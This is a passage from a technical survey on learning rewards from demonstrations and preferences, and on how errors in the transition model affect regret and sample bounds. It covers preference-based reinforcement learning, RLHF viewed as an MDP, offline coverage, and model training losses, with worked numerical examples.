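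The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. In three grid environments, the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and tended to head for a distant goal when a nearby waypoint was safer. The error in the inferred goal reward rose gradually as the demonstrators' beliefs became less accurate. The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, when demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines.

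They also collected landing attempts from ten people, who generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The learner's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as its model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played. But in each of these tests the learner had to infer only one number, either the goal's reward or the pad's location, which is much less ambiguous than inferring a separate reward for every state and action.

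### Using the reward in another environment

People often infer a reward so they can use it in an environment where nobody has given demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2023) show that, under the standard models of behaviour, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to work with arbitrary new transitions, even if the learner knows both environments exactly. The guarantee holds only when the environments differ just in where episodes start.

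One environment may not provide enough equations to determine the reward. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between pushes A and B with some randomness, and the learner can work out from the choice frequencies how much better A is. Let x be the difference between the immediate rewards for A and B, and let v be the reward for reaching the charger. If A reaches the charger with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, the advantage of A is x + 0.5v. An observed advantage of 0.4 fits both x = 0.4 with v = 0 and x = −0.1 with v = 1. Reaching the charger is worth nothing under the first reward but is the main goal under the second.

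A second environment can determine both x and v. If A now reaches the charger with probability 0.5 and B still does so with probability 0.3, the advantage is x + 0.2v. Suppose the learner observes an advantage of 0.1. Subtracting the two equations gives 0.3v = 0.3, so v = 1 and x = −0.1.

This works reliably only if the environments differ enough. If the probability for A falls only from 0.8 to 0.79, the advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.39, and subtracting gives 0.01v = 0.01. This still gives v = 1, but a small error in the probabilities now changes the answer a lot. If the learner estimates 0.81 instead of 0.8 in the first environment, it gets v = 0.5. With the earlier pair of environments, which differs more, the same error gives v = 0.97.

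Villin and colleagues cite results by Cao and colleagues (2021), Rolland and colleagues (2022) and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in the reward. These results concern demonstrators who choose partly at random in a known way. A demonstrator who always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much, so the reward remains partly ambiguous.

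### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose environments from a fixed list. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows the transitions in every environment. It first cycles through the list to estimate the weights roughly. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that should reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain and affect behaviour in at least one listed environment.

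After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any listed environment is of order

d*·d_U/(nm),

leaving out logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in which the listed environments can reveal the weights, and d* is a related measure that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The bound holds if m isn't too large and the first phase takes up at most half of the rounds. The number of environments affects only the length of this phase. For a learner that simply keeps cycling through the list, the paper's analysis replaces d_U with the number of environments. With 100 environments and d_U = 10, active selection therefore has a bound ten times lower.

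For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term for weights that matter in that environment but can't be learned from any environment on the list. A more varied list can reduce this term, but more demonstrations don't.

The researchers tested the method on random problems with 20 states and five actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a list of ten environments, then measured the learner's largest loss over 1,000 new ones. In one kind of list, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much more distinctive than others.

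| Method | Similar degree of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without the first phase | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Active selection with the first phase | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Cycling through the list | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Behavioural cloning from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

When the environments differed to a similar degree, having several of them mattered far more than actively choosing among them. Active selection helped most with the uneven lists, where it reduced the loss by about a third compared with cycling through the environments. The first phase, which the proof requires, didn't help in either case.

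In the last two rows, a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in new environments than a copied policy did, although the inferred reward transferred better in the earlier test on a nine-cell grid. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't by itself make behaviour transfer better.

Villin and colleagues also used 100 random mazes with 49 cells each. Active selection without the first phase reached the same loss with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. It often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered evenly around these mazes, which showed that no reachable cell was better than another.

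### Checks before using an inferred reward

We can test for many of these problems by inferring the reward again under several transition models that fit the data. Suppose 400 samples of push A at the junction give an estimate of 0.49. The standard error is 0.025, so the true probability could plausibly be between 0.44 and 0.54. At one end of this range the expert seems to prefer the pit, and at the other the charger. The data therefore don't show which one the expert prefers, and the learner shouldn't pick one just because the estimate is below 0.5. If the expert may have misjudged the dynamics, we should also include transition models that the expert could plausibly have believed.

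It is better to compare the resulting rewards by how they rank policies than by their individual entries. A designer can list some policies, including ones the expert would never use, and calculate their values under each inferred reward, using the transitions of the environment where the learner will act. At the original junction, the two candidate rewards disagree about policies whose values differ by only 0.02, which hardly matters if the tolerance is 0.5. In the warehouse where the outcome of each push is certain, they disagree about policies whose values differ by 2. If the rankings conflict by more than the tolerance, demonstrations from a clearly different environment will probably help more than further demonstrations from the same one.

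The designer should have a reason for restricting the reward that doesn't come from the demonstrations. If the designer knows that only arriving at the charger matters, a reward that depends only on the cell is reasonable. If the restriction only serves to make the answer unique, the designer can relax it, for example by allowing small rewards for individual pushes, and see whether the preferred policy changes. An empty feasible set means that the restriction, the transition estimate or the assumption of an optimal expert is wrong. The designer should find out which before lowering the margin to make some reward fit.

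## Learning a reward from preferences between trajectories

People can often tell which of two recordings of the cart shows better driving, even if they couldn't drive it well themselves or score every push. They also don't need to know how slippery the floor is, because the recordings show what happened. An error in P̂ therefore can't reverse what a label implies about the reward, though it can reverse what a demonstration implies. The learner still needs the transitions later to predict which trajectories a new policy will produce, and more labels don't improve that prediction. In the main example below, collecting 100 labels per episode instead of one lowers the regret bound by 90% if the learner knows the transitions, but by only 7% if it doesn't.

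### What labels can and cannot identify

Most of the theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Two trajectories with equal total reward each win half the time. A trajectory wins 73% of the time if its total is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

The labels depend only on the difference between the two trajectories' totals, so a reward that adds 3 to every trajectory's total would produce the same labels. Labels also can't be used to distinguish two reward tables that reward the cart at different steps but give every trajectory the same total. Neither ambiguity affects planning, because switching between such rewards changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Demonstrations are much more ambiguous, because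 a reward of 0 everywhere always explains them. With preferences, that reward would make either label equally likely for every pair, and the data would soon rule it out.

Large differences in total reward are hard to measure because σ is nearly flat at large values. Telling a difference of 1 from a difference of 0 takes about five labels, but telling 10 from 9 takes more than 10,000, because the better trajectory wins almost every time whether the difference is 9 or 10. Many bounds therefore contain a factor κ, the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible differences, where σ′ is the slope of σ. κ is about 5 if totals differ by at most 1, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10.

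### Where the transition error enters

The value of a policy π is a sum over all trajectories:

value = Σ over τ of Pr(τ | π, P) · R(τ).

Labels provide information about R, but expected reward also depends on the transition probabilities that weight it. Suppose the cart can wait, for a total reward of 1, or drive. Driving leads either to the charger, for a total of 2, or to a pit, for a total of 0. With enough labels, the learner finds that reaching the charger is worth 1 more than waiting and falling into the pit is worth 1 less. Driving is therefore better only if it reaches the charger more than half the time. If the true probability is 0.45 and the learner estimates 0.55, it drives and loses 0.1 per episode on average. A few hundred more drives would probably correct this error, but more labels on the same recordings wouldn't.

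### One algorithm, with and without the transitions

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse the same algorithm for known and unknown transitions. In each episode, the learner runs its own policy once and a fixed reference policy once, producing two trajectories. Several sources, which may be people or reward models, then each label the pair. The learner's score is the probability that an ideal rater would prefer its trajectory to the reference trajectory. Regret is the shortfall in this probability compared with the best policy, summed over episodes, so it can't exceed the number of episodes.

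This score can rank policies differently from expected reward. If the reference always earns 0, a policy that always earns 1 wins 73.1% of the time. A policy that earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise has a higher expected reward, 1.5, but wins 72.6% of the time. The score can also hide losses if the reference is weak. When the reference is worse by 5, reducing the policy's reward by 1 lowers its win rate by only about one percentage point.

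Besides the number of episodes K and the horizon H, the bounds use these symbols:

- M is the number of labels per episode.
- d_T is the number of known features that describe a trajectory, such as its time at the charger or its number of collisions. The total reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the learner has to find the weights.
- d_P is the number of unknown weights in the transition model for each step. If the floor behaves like a mixture of five known floors, from dry to icy, then d_P = 5.
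- ω limits how unreliable the sources are. For each source, we take the difference between its preference probability and the ideal one in every episode. The sum of these differences, ignoring their signs, is at most ω.

Without constants and logarithms, the regret bounds are

known transitions: d_T√(K/M) + d_T·ω

unknown transitions: d_T√(K/M) + (d_T + H·d_P)·ω + √(H²d_P³K).

If K = 1,000,000, d_T = 10, d_P = 5, H = 10 and the sources are perfectly reliable (ω = 0), the last term is √(100·125·1,000,000), or about 112,000.

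| Labels per episode | Labels in total | Bound, known transitions | Bound, unknown transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 122,000 |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 113,000 |

The first term shrinks because the algorithm can average the labels. A single label has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, while the average of 100 independent labels has one of at most 0.05. But all 100 raters watch the same two recordings, and the learner's recording contains ten transitions however many people watch it. As Shi and colleagues point out, the number of sources therefore doesn't affect the transition term. The abstract's bound, √(K/M) + ω, leaves out this term, so it describes the benefit of extra labels correctly only when the transitions are known.

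In this example, extra episodes lower the bound on the average regret per episode much more than extra labels do. With 2 million episodes and one label each, the bound falls from 0.122 to 0.086. With 1 million episodes and 100 labels each, it falls only to 0.113, although the learner has to collect 50 times as many labels.

The example also assumes that five numbers describe the transitions at each step. A table for the cart's 20 cells would need one weight for every combination of cell, push and next cell, so d_P would be 1,600. The transition term would then be larger than K, and the bound would not be useful until about 410 billion episodes.

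### How the algorithm uses the two kinds of data

In each episode, the algorithm fits a reward to the labels and a transition model P̂ to the recorded next states. It then runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of the chance of beating the reference. Like the optimistic learners that observe rewards, it adds separate bonuses for uncertainty about the reward and about the transitions. The transition bonus covers both the learner's predicted trajectory and the reference's. When the true transition model P is known, the algorithm uses it in place of P̂ and drops the transition bonus.

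A learner that observes rewards can fit the transition model by checking whether P̂ correctly predicts the value of the next state. Here, the learner sees no reward for individual steps, and the total reward may depend on the whole history. For each state and action, the algorithm therefore looks for the value function on which the plausible transition models disagree most. It then compares its prediction of that function's value at the next state with the value at the state it actually reaches.

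The weights in these fits limit the regret caused by unreliable sources. If the algorithm pooled all labels and treated them as accurate, the regret could be of order ω√K, which is 100,000 for ω = 100, even though each source is off by only 0.0001 per episode on average. The algorithm instead gives less weight to episodes about which it is very uncertain, and the term for unreliable labels in the known-transition bound is then only d_T·ω = 1,000.

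Unreliable labels do more harm when the transitions are unknown. In the example, the factor in front of ω rises from 10 to 60. The labels influence which policies the learner runs, and so which transitions it observes, although they can't change the recorded next states.

Some dependence on ω is unavoidable. If one of two actions is better by ω/K but all sources answer at random, the sources are still within their limit. The learner can't tell the actions apart and loses about ω/2 in total, however many sources it has. With known transitions, the term for unreliable labels is larger than the first term once ω exceeds √(K/M). For a million episodes, that threshold is an average deviation of 0.001 with one source and 0.0001 with 100 sources, so large panels of raters are worthwhile only if the raters are nearly unbiased.

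### Whether the transition term is necessary

The figure of 112,000 is an upper bound for one algorithm. Shi and colleagues' lower bound is of order max(√(K/M), ω) and has no separate term for the transitions, so it doesn't rule out a learner that avoids needing this extra data.

In the earlier *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) prove that worst-case regret is at least of order d_P√K + d_T√K with one label per episode. The d_P√K term comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards. A learner that knows the rewards can use σ to generate any number of labels itself, so labels from people give it no new information. This implies that the d_P√K term remains for any M.

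In the example, d_P√K is only 5,000. Chen and colleagues (2022) cite a larger bound, the ordinary lower bound of d_P√(H³K), which applies when the transitions vary by step and the total reward can reach H. Rescaling the total reward to at most 1 divides this bound by H, giving d_P√(HK), or about 15,800. Some term for learning the transitions is therefore necessary, but nobody has proved that it has to be as large as 112,000. Shi and colleagues leave a tighter transition term to future work.

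Both papers' upper bounds have a transition term of the general form √(D·H·K·log N), and the gap comes from different values of D and log N. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner that has fitted all its earlier data can keep making wrong predictions in new situations. N is the number of transition models needed to approximate every model under consideration. Chen and colleagues (2022) study transitions that are the same at every step, so D and log N are both about d_P, and the term is d_P√(HK). Shi and colleagues use H·d_P for D and d_P² for log N. They attribute the increase to the part of the algorithm that deals with the effect of unreliable labels on the transition data. The increase may be smaller for a learner with reliable labels.

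The algorithm in *Human-in-the-loop* works with general classes of transition and preference models and doesn't require an underlying reward. It assumes only that some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy. In each episode, it keeps all policies that could still be the best and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. This uses data efficiently, but the authors acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient. Preferences may depend on the whole trajectory, so the best policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the learner can't plan backwards one step at a time.

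The same paper also considers comparisons among more than two trajectories. If the learner runs n policies and people compare every pair of the resulting trajectories, ten trajectories give 45 labels instead of the five from separate pairs. For a fixed total number of trajectories, this reduces the preference term by a factor of √n and leaves the transition term unchanged, which matches the pattern for multiple raters.

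### Tabular transitions

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, made an earlier comparison of the two cases, with a table of unknown transition probabilities. The learner runs two policies in each of T rounds and receives one label. Regret is the average loss in total reward of the two policies. With d trajectory features, their theorems give bounds of order

known transitions: κd√T

unknown transitions: κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5·S√(AdT).

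(The abstract of the paper gives different formulas, including an extra factor of SH for known transitions.)

If we set d = 10 and cap the cart's total reward at 1, κ is about 5 and a 5% error is 0.05. The bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after about 1 million rounds with known transitions and about 19 billion with unknown ones. Both figures omit constants and logarithms, and the second comes from an upper bound that is loose in its dependence on the horizon.

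Their algorithm requires a label in every round, even when the round is needed only to learn the transitions. If learning the floor takes 19 billion rounds, people have to provide 19 billion labels, although about a million would be enough to learn the reward.

### Exploring first and asking for labels later

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this waste by changing the order. Their algorithm, REGIME, has five stages:

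1. It explores without any reward, using a method for reward-free exploration, until P̂ predicts the trajectories of every policy well enough.
2. It uses P̂ to choose N pairs of policies. Each new pair should differ in features that the earlier pairs compared poorly, for example in how often the cart collides with something.
3. It runs both policies of each pair once and records the trajectories.
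4. People label all N pairs, and the algorithm fits the reward that makes these labels most likely.
5. It plans with the fitted reward and P̂.

Trajectory pairs and labels now have separate counts. Zhan and colleagues give the following counts, leaving out the horizon and the sizes of the features and weights. The figures for the cart use d = 10, a maximum total reward of 1 and ε = 0.05.

| Method | Pairs of trajectories | The cart | Labels | The cart |
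|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 7,400,000 | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 7,400,000 |
| Zhan and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | 7,400,000 | κ²d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

The figures for *Dueling RL* here are much lower than the 19 billion above because they omit the horizon. REGIME's full bound on labels also contains a factor of H⁵, so neither row predicts what a real project would need. The comparison shows which quantities depend on the size of the environment. With 2,000 cells instead of 20, the number of trajectory pairs rises to about 64 billion, while the number of labels stays at 1 million.

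If a label costs $1 and a pair of trajectories costs one cent, the first method costs about $7.5 million and the second about $1.1 million. Both methods use the same total number of trajectories, so all the savings come from not asking people to label trajectories that the learner needs only for P̂.

With REGIME, many raters can also label one batch of trajectory pairs in parallel without waiting for the learner, whereas in the other two algorithms the next pair depends on the labels so far. As with any reward-free exploration, REGIME's learner may earn little reward while it collects the data.

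The number of labels is independent of the number of cells only if ten features are enough to describe the reward. If the designer knows nothing about the reward, each of the 80 combinations of cell and push needs its own feature, and the number of labels rises 64-fold to about 66 million.

In larger problems, the learner can replace the table of transitions with a model too. Zhan and colleagues give a version for linear models in which neither the number of labels nor the amount of exploration depends on the number of states. The number of labels is again of order κ²d²/ε², but the bound on exploration contains H⁹ and at least d⁵.

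### Rewards that are large compared with the raters' noise

The factor κ² can affect the label count more than anything else. If the cart's total reward can reach 10 on the scale of the Bradley–Terry model, then κ² is about 485 million, and reducing the error to 0.5 takes about 190 billion labels. The scale matters because it determines how often raters disagree. At a total of 10, they almost never disagree about the best and the worst trajectories, so their labels show which trajectory is better but hardly show by how much.

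Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two actions in the same state instead. In their model, the rater judges each action by the total reward it leads to if the best policy chooses every later action. One bad push rarely ruins an episode, so the difference between the two actions' totals is often much smaller than the difference between the best and worst trajectories. If it is at most 1, κ² falls from 485 million to about 26.

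However, the label now depends on the transitions. A rater who compares driving with waiting has to judge how likely the cart is to arrive. If the rater misjudges this, the error carries over to the learned reward, as it does when a demonstrator has wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Comparing two complete recordings avoids this problem.

### Turning preferences into ordinary rewards

Preferences can also supply approximate rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. We fix one reference trajectory and ask people to compare it repeatedly with a new one. If the new trajectory wins 73 of 100 comparisons, inverting σ puts its total reward about 1.0 above the reference's, with a standard error of about 0.2. Wang, Liu and Jin showed in 2023 that this idea gives a reduction that works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in the reward. It collects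 new labels only when the earlier ones don't determine a trajectory's reward well enough.

The reduction also lets the ordinary algorithm determine the number of episodes, including those needed to learn the transitions, while the number of labels depends on how hard the reward is to learn. An algorithm that needs fewer episodes when the transitions are unknown therefore also reduces the number of episodes needed to learn from preferences.

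### When a language model knows its transitions

Developers often train language models on preferences between responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). We can treat writing a response as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the transition adds that token to the text. This transition is deterministic and the learner knows it exactly, so the dynamics are known for single responses.

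The number of states doesn't matter here because the learner needs no samples to determine what happens when it adds a token. If the transitions were unknown, a tabular bound would be enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The learner can also calculate the probability of any response under any policy. It has to sample prompts because the distribution of users' prompts is unknown, but its policy doesn't affect that distribution. Finding the best response may still take a lot of computation.

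In this case, extra labels are as useful as Shi and colleagues' first bound suggests. Reward models can supply them cheaply, which makes a large M realistic, but the models' bias then limits how much the extra labels help. Shi and colleagues mention sources that differ on what counts as helpful or harmless, or on how long a response should be. If many reward models share a bias toward long answers, averaging them doesn't remove it.

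The transitions become unknown when something outside the model adds to the text. Suppose an assistant can answer a vague question immediately, which solves the user's problem 60% of the time, or ask for details first, which solves it 90% of the time if the user replies. Asking is better only if more than two thirds of users reply. Labels on complete conversations show that people prefer solved problems to abandoned ones, but not what proportion of users will reply. Estimating this proportion with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 conversations in which the assistant asks for details. Collecting 100 labels on a single conversation would provide almost no information about it.

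A simulated user costs less than a real one, but it is still only an estimate, P̂, of the transition dynamics. If simulated users always reply and only half of real users do, the assistant learns to ask for details and solves 45% of problems instead of 60%.

If a tool is a program running in an isolated copy of a computer, the learner can often restart it from a saved state and so has something close to a simulator. A live website or a colleague's inbox may change between visits, and the learner can't restore its earlier state, so it has to learn in episodes.

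The relevant horizon may be much shorter than the number of tokens. In a conversation with five replies of 200 tokens each, the model takes 1,000 steps, but the user responds only four times between replies. In the exact formula for the value error, steps with known transitions contribute no transition error, so this error can arise only at the user's four responses. The relevant horizon is still long for an agent that calls tools hundreds of times.

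What people label in such tasks also matters. If they compare complete conversations, the labels concern only the reward. If they compare two replies mid-conversation, they have to guess how the user would respond to each. A rater who expects every user to answer a clarifying question will prefer the reply that asks one, and the label doesn't show whether that preference reflects what the rater wants or what the rater expects users to do.

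## Logged data and neural network models of the environment

A learner that has only a fixed log from an earlier policy can't run another episode to correct its estimates. People may still be able to compare recordings, so a project can often collect more data about the reward even when it can't collect more about the transitions.

### Coverage and pessimism

Coverage describes how well the log represents the cells and pushes that a good policy uses. To measure it, we take each combination of cell, push and step and divide its probability under the good policy by its probability in the log. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient, and lower is better. Suppose the good policy pushes the cart through a certain doorway in every episode, but the old policy did so in only one episode out of 100. The ratio for that push is 100, and 10,000 logged episodes contain about 100 samples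 of it. If the old policy never used the doorway, the ratio is infinite and logging more episodes from that policy doesn't help.

Pessimism means penalising what is uncertain, as the planner did after exploring without a reward, so that it works with the lowest values the data still allow. If the pessimistic value V̂ never exceeds the real value V, the loss of the chosen policy π̂ is limited in two steps:

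V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*).

The first step holds because V̂(π̂) is at most V(π̂), and the second because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value. Only the error for π* remains, so the log only has to cover one good policy, rather than every policy the planner might choose. The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so if the log doesn't cover the best policy, the learner can still do about as well as the best policy the log does cover.

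### Rewards and transitions need different coverage

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), who also developed REGIME, study a log of N pairs of trajectories with one preference label per pair in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm keeps every reward that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose worst-case value over these rewards is highest. If the learner doesn't know P, it also keeps every transition model that fits the recorded next states, and takes the worst case over both. Leaving out constants and the confidence term, the loss is at most

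known transitions: C_r·κ·√(D_r/N)

unknown transitions: C_r·κ·√(D_r/N) + H·R_max·C_P·√(D_P/N).

κ again measures how flat the preference curve gets, and R_max is the largest total reward. D_r and D_P measure how many reward functions and transition models the learner has to choose between, and are roughly the numbers of unknown weights in each. C_r and C_P are separate coverage coefficients for the reward and the transitions.

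Either coefficient can be infinite when the other is small. If both trajectories in every logged pair spend the same time at the charger, the labels contain no information about the charger's reward, even though the log may be enough to learn exactly how the cart slides on the way there. In another log, the labels might be enough to determine the charger's reward, but every trajectory reaches it by the same route. A policy that takes an untried shortcut then has a known reward and unknown transitions.

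Suppose the cart's total reward is at most 1, there are ten trajectory features, κ = 5, and both coverage coefficients equal 2. The reward term falls to 0.05 after 400,000 pairs. With a table of transitions, which has 1,520 unknown probabilities at each step, the transition term falls to 0.05 only after about 240 million pairs. These are upper bounds without constants, but the gap is large enough to show that most of the data would be needed to estimate the transitions.

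The two coefficients also measure different kinds of coverage. For learning the transitions, the log only needs to cover each step of the good policy separately, because a recorded next state provides information about one step. A label concerns a whole trajectory. If the old policy made the right push half the time at each of ten steps, the step-by-step ratio is 2, but the complete sequence of right pushes appears in one episode out of 1,024. Zhan and colleagues prove that step-by-step coverage isn't sufficient for learning from such labels. In their worst case, the loss stays above a fixed level however large the log is, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps.

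That worst case allows very general rewards. When a few features describe the reward, C_r can be much smaller, because the learner can estimate the same weights from labels on other trajectories. Labels determine only differences in reward, so the algorithm measures every policy against a reference. If the learner knows P and the reference is the policy that produced the log, then with high probability the chosen policy is at least as good as the logged one.

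### Buying labels when the transition data are fixed

Estimating the transitions doesn't require labels, so unlabelled recordings can reduce the transition term. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) fit P̂ to the log once and then ask people for preferences, counting the two kinds of data separately. Let ε_T be the loss that would remain if the learner knew the true reward but still had to estimate the transitions from the log. In their analysis, reducing the total loss to ε takes on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² preference labels.

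Poor transition data therefore increase the number of labels the learner needs. With a target of 0.5, reducing ε_T from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the error allowed in the reward from 0.1 to 0.4, so the learner needs one sixteenth as many labels. If ε_T is above the target, the analysis gives no guarantee, however many labels the learner has.

Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, can show people trajectories that are not in the log. It lists the policies that would be best under some plausible reward, picks the two whose comparison is most uncertain, and simulates both with P̂. It is optimistic about rewards because labels can correct an estimate that is too high, and pessimistic about transitions because it has no way to correct errors in P̂. Pace and colleagues compared it with a method that requests labels for the most uncertain pairs in the log, and with an online method that can run new episodes. The table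 gives the number of labels each method needed, averaged over six runs, to come within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Environment | Recorded pairs | Simulated pairs (Sim-OPRL) | New real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 71 | 50 | 36 |
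| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

In the sepsis task, the online method, which could improve its transition estimate while it learned the reward, needed a third as many labels as Sim-OPRL. Sim-OPRL also needed fewer labels in the Star MDP when Pace and colleagues gave it larger logs.

### How the training loss can spoil a model

A camera image has too many possible values for a table of counts, so learners with large state spaces usually fit a neural network. Such models are often said to make errors that compound over long predictions. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that accumulation over steps is probably not the main cause of these errors. By the simulation lemma, the value error, as a share of the largest possible value, grows only in proportion to the horizon, and model-free methods (which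 learn values or policies without a transition model) often do worse. But the lemma assumes that the one-step error is small in L1 distance, which the usual way of training a network doesn't ensure.

The theory assumes that the model is trained by maximum likelihood. The model gives a probability to every possible next state, and training raises the probability of the next states recorded in the data. With enough data and a suitable class of models, the L1 distance becomes small. In practice, many networks predict a single next state and are trained to minimise the squared distance between this prediction and the next state recorded in the data.

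Suppose a push sends the cart around a pillar at 0, to position −1 or +1 with equal probability. A network that predicts +1 is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. A network that predicts 0 is always off by 1, so its average squared error is 1. Training on squared error therefore favours 0, where the cart can never be. No single prediction has a lower squared error, but the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions is 2, the largest possible, and more data won't change the prediction. A likelihood-trained model would give each side a probability of one half.

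A learned reward adds to the problem because nobody has labelled a cart inside a pillar, so the reward network's output at 0 is only an estimate based on data from other positions. If that estimate is high, the planner will choose the push for a reward that doesn't exist. Jiang cites experiments by Talvitie (2017) in which models trained on raw pixels produced images the real system could never generate, often followed by rapidly growing errors.

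Squared error is safe when nearby states have similar values and the transitions are nearly deterministic. If the estimated value changes by at most L per unit of distance, a prediction that is off by 0.1 changes that value by at most 0.1L. Squared error also works in standard linear control problems, where the value function is smooth and, with Gaussian noise, minimising squared error is the same as maximising the likelihood.

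Another approach is to train the model to predict rewards several steps ahead without predicting states. Its loss is a simplified form of the one used in MuZero, a 2020 system that learned to play board games and Atari games. Jiang shows that this loss can favour a wrong model. In a version with the pillar, suppose steering left earns 1 on the left side and 0 on the right, while steering right earns 0 on the left and 1 on the right. A cart that observes its position can always earn 1. The data come from random steering, and the loss compares each recorded reward with the model's prediction for the same action.

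The true model draws a side at random, which matches the recorded side half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A wrong model that puts the cart in a middle state that doesn't exist, where either action earns 0.5, has an average squared error of 0.25. Under the wrong model, the best policy has a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

In deterministic environments, unlimited data would remove the problem, but the amount needed can be enormous. Jiang gives an example of a model that is wrong about only one action sequence, always going right, for which it predicts a reward of 100 when the true reward is 0. Choosing actions at random produces that sequence once in 1,024 episodes of ten steps, and about once in a billion episodes of 30 steps.

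### Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

Reinforcement learning agents have used learned models to simulate experience since Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, which mixes real transitions with predicted ones. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), from 2019, limits the effect of model errors by keeping simulated trajectories (rollouts) short and using an ensemble of networks. Later planners similarly predict a few steps with the model, then use a learned value function to estimate the remaining reward.

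With the earlier figures of γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.01 and ε_R = 0.05, the simulation lemma's bound on the value error over the full horizon is 49.5 from transitions plus 5 from rewards. With a seven-step rollout and a correct value function, the model can misplace the cart in only seven steps, and the transition part falls to about 3.4. If the learner trains the value function on real transitions but with the same reward estimate, the reward part stays at 5 and becomes the larger of the two. Any other error in the value function is multiplied by 0.99⁷, or about 0.93.

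An uncertainty penalty works on the other side of the problem, by making poorly known pushes less attractive. MOPO, from 2020, subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions from each reward. Pace and colleagues subtract one for each estimate:

r̂ − λ_R·u_R − λ_T·u_T.

Each estimate uses several trained networks. The reward uncertainty u_R is the largest disagreement among the reward networks. The transition uncertainty u_T is the largest L1 disagreement among the transition networks, multiplied by the largest total reward. For example, if the reward networks average 0.8 and differ by 0.2, u_R is 0.2. If the transition networks differ by 0.1 and the total reward can reach 10, u_T is 1. With both penalty weights λ set to 1, the penalised reward is 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The theory doesn't provide usable values for the two weights, so the designer has to tune them.

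The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. In the pillar example, they would all predict 0 if they were trained with squared error, even though that position is impossible.

Newer systems rely much more on the model. Timor and colleagues name Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4, both from 2025, as current examples of training policies entirely on imagined trajectories. Dreamer 3 uses one configuration for many control tasks, and Dreamer 4 learns long tasks from logged data. Both predict a compact internal state instead of each pixel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places diffusion models and large pretrained world models at the frontier, and argues that a useful model only has to predict what matters for decisions. Ordinary prediction losses don't ensure this, because they minimise prediction error rather than the loss in reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*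 (2026) lists this mismatch among the main limitations of learned models.

### When an error in one model affects the other

Reward and transition errors don't amplify each other in a finite MDP, but they can with neural networks, because the learner evaluates the reward network at predicted states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the reward error at each step by the reward network's own error plus its slope times the distance between the predicted and real states. If this distance starts at 0 and grows by 0.02 per step, and the reward network's own error is 0.02, then with a slope of 1 the total error over ten steps is at most 45·0.02 + 10·0.02 = 1.1. With a slope of 5, it is at most 4.7, even though neither network is less accurate on real data. Testing a reward network's accuracy on recorded states is therefore not enough if the learner will use it on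 predicted states.

Errors in P̂ can also distort the reward while the learner is still fitting it. This happens when the learner fits the reward to preferences but can't observe the full state, because it then uses P̂ to compute a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose labels show that a trajectory is worth 0.4 more than waiting, and the correct belief is that it ended at the charger with probability 0.8, so the charger is worth 0.5. If an error in P̂ lowers that probability to 0.5, the learner infers that the charger is worth 0.8, and further labels make it more certain of this wrong value.

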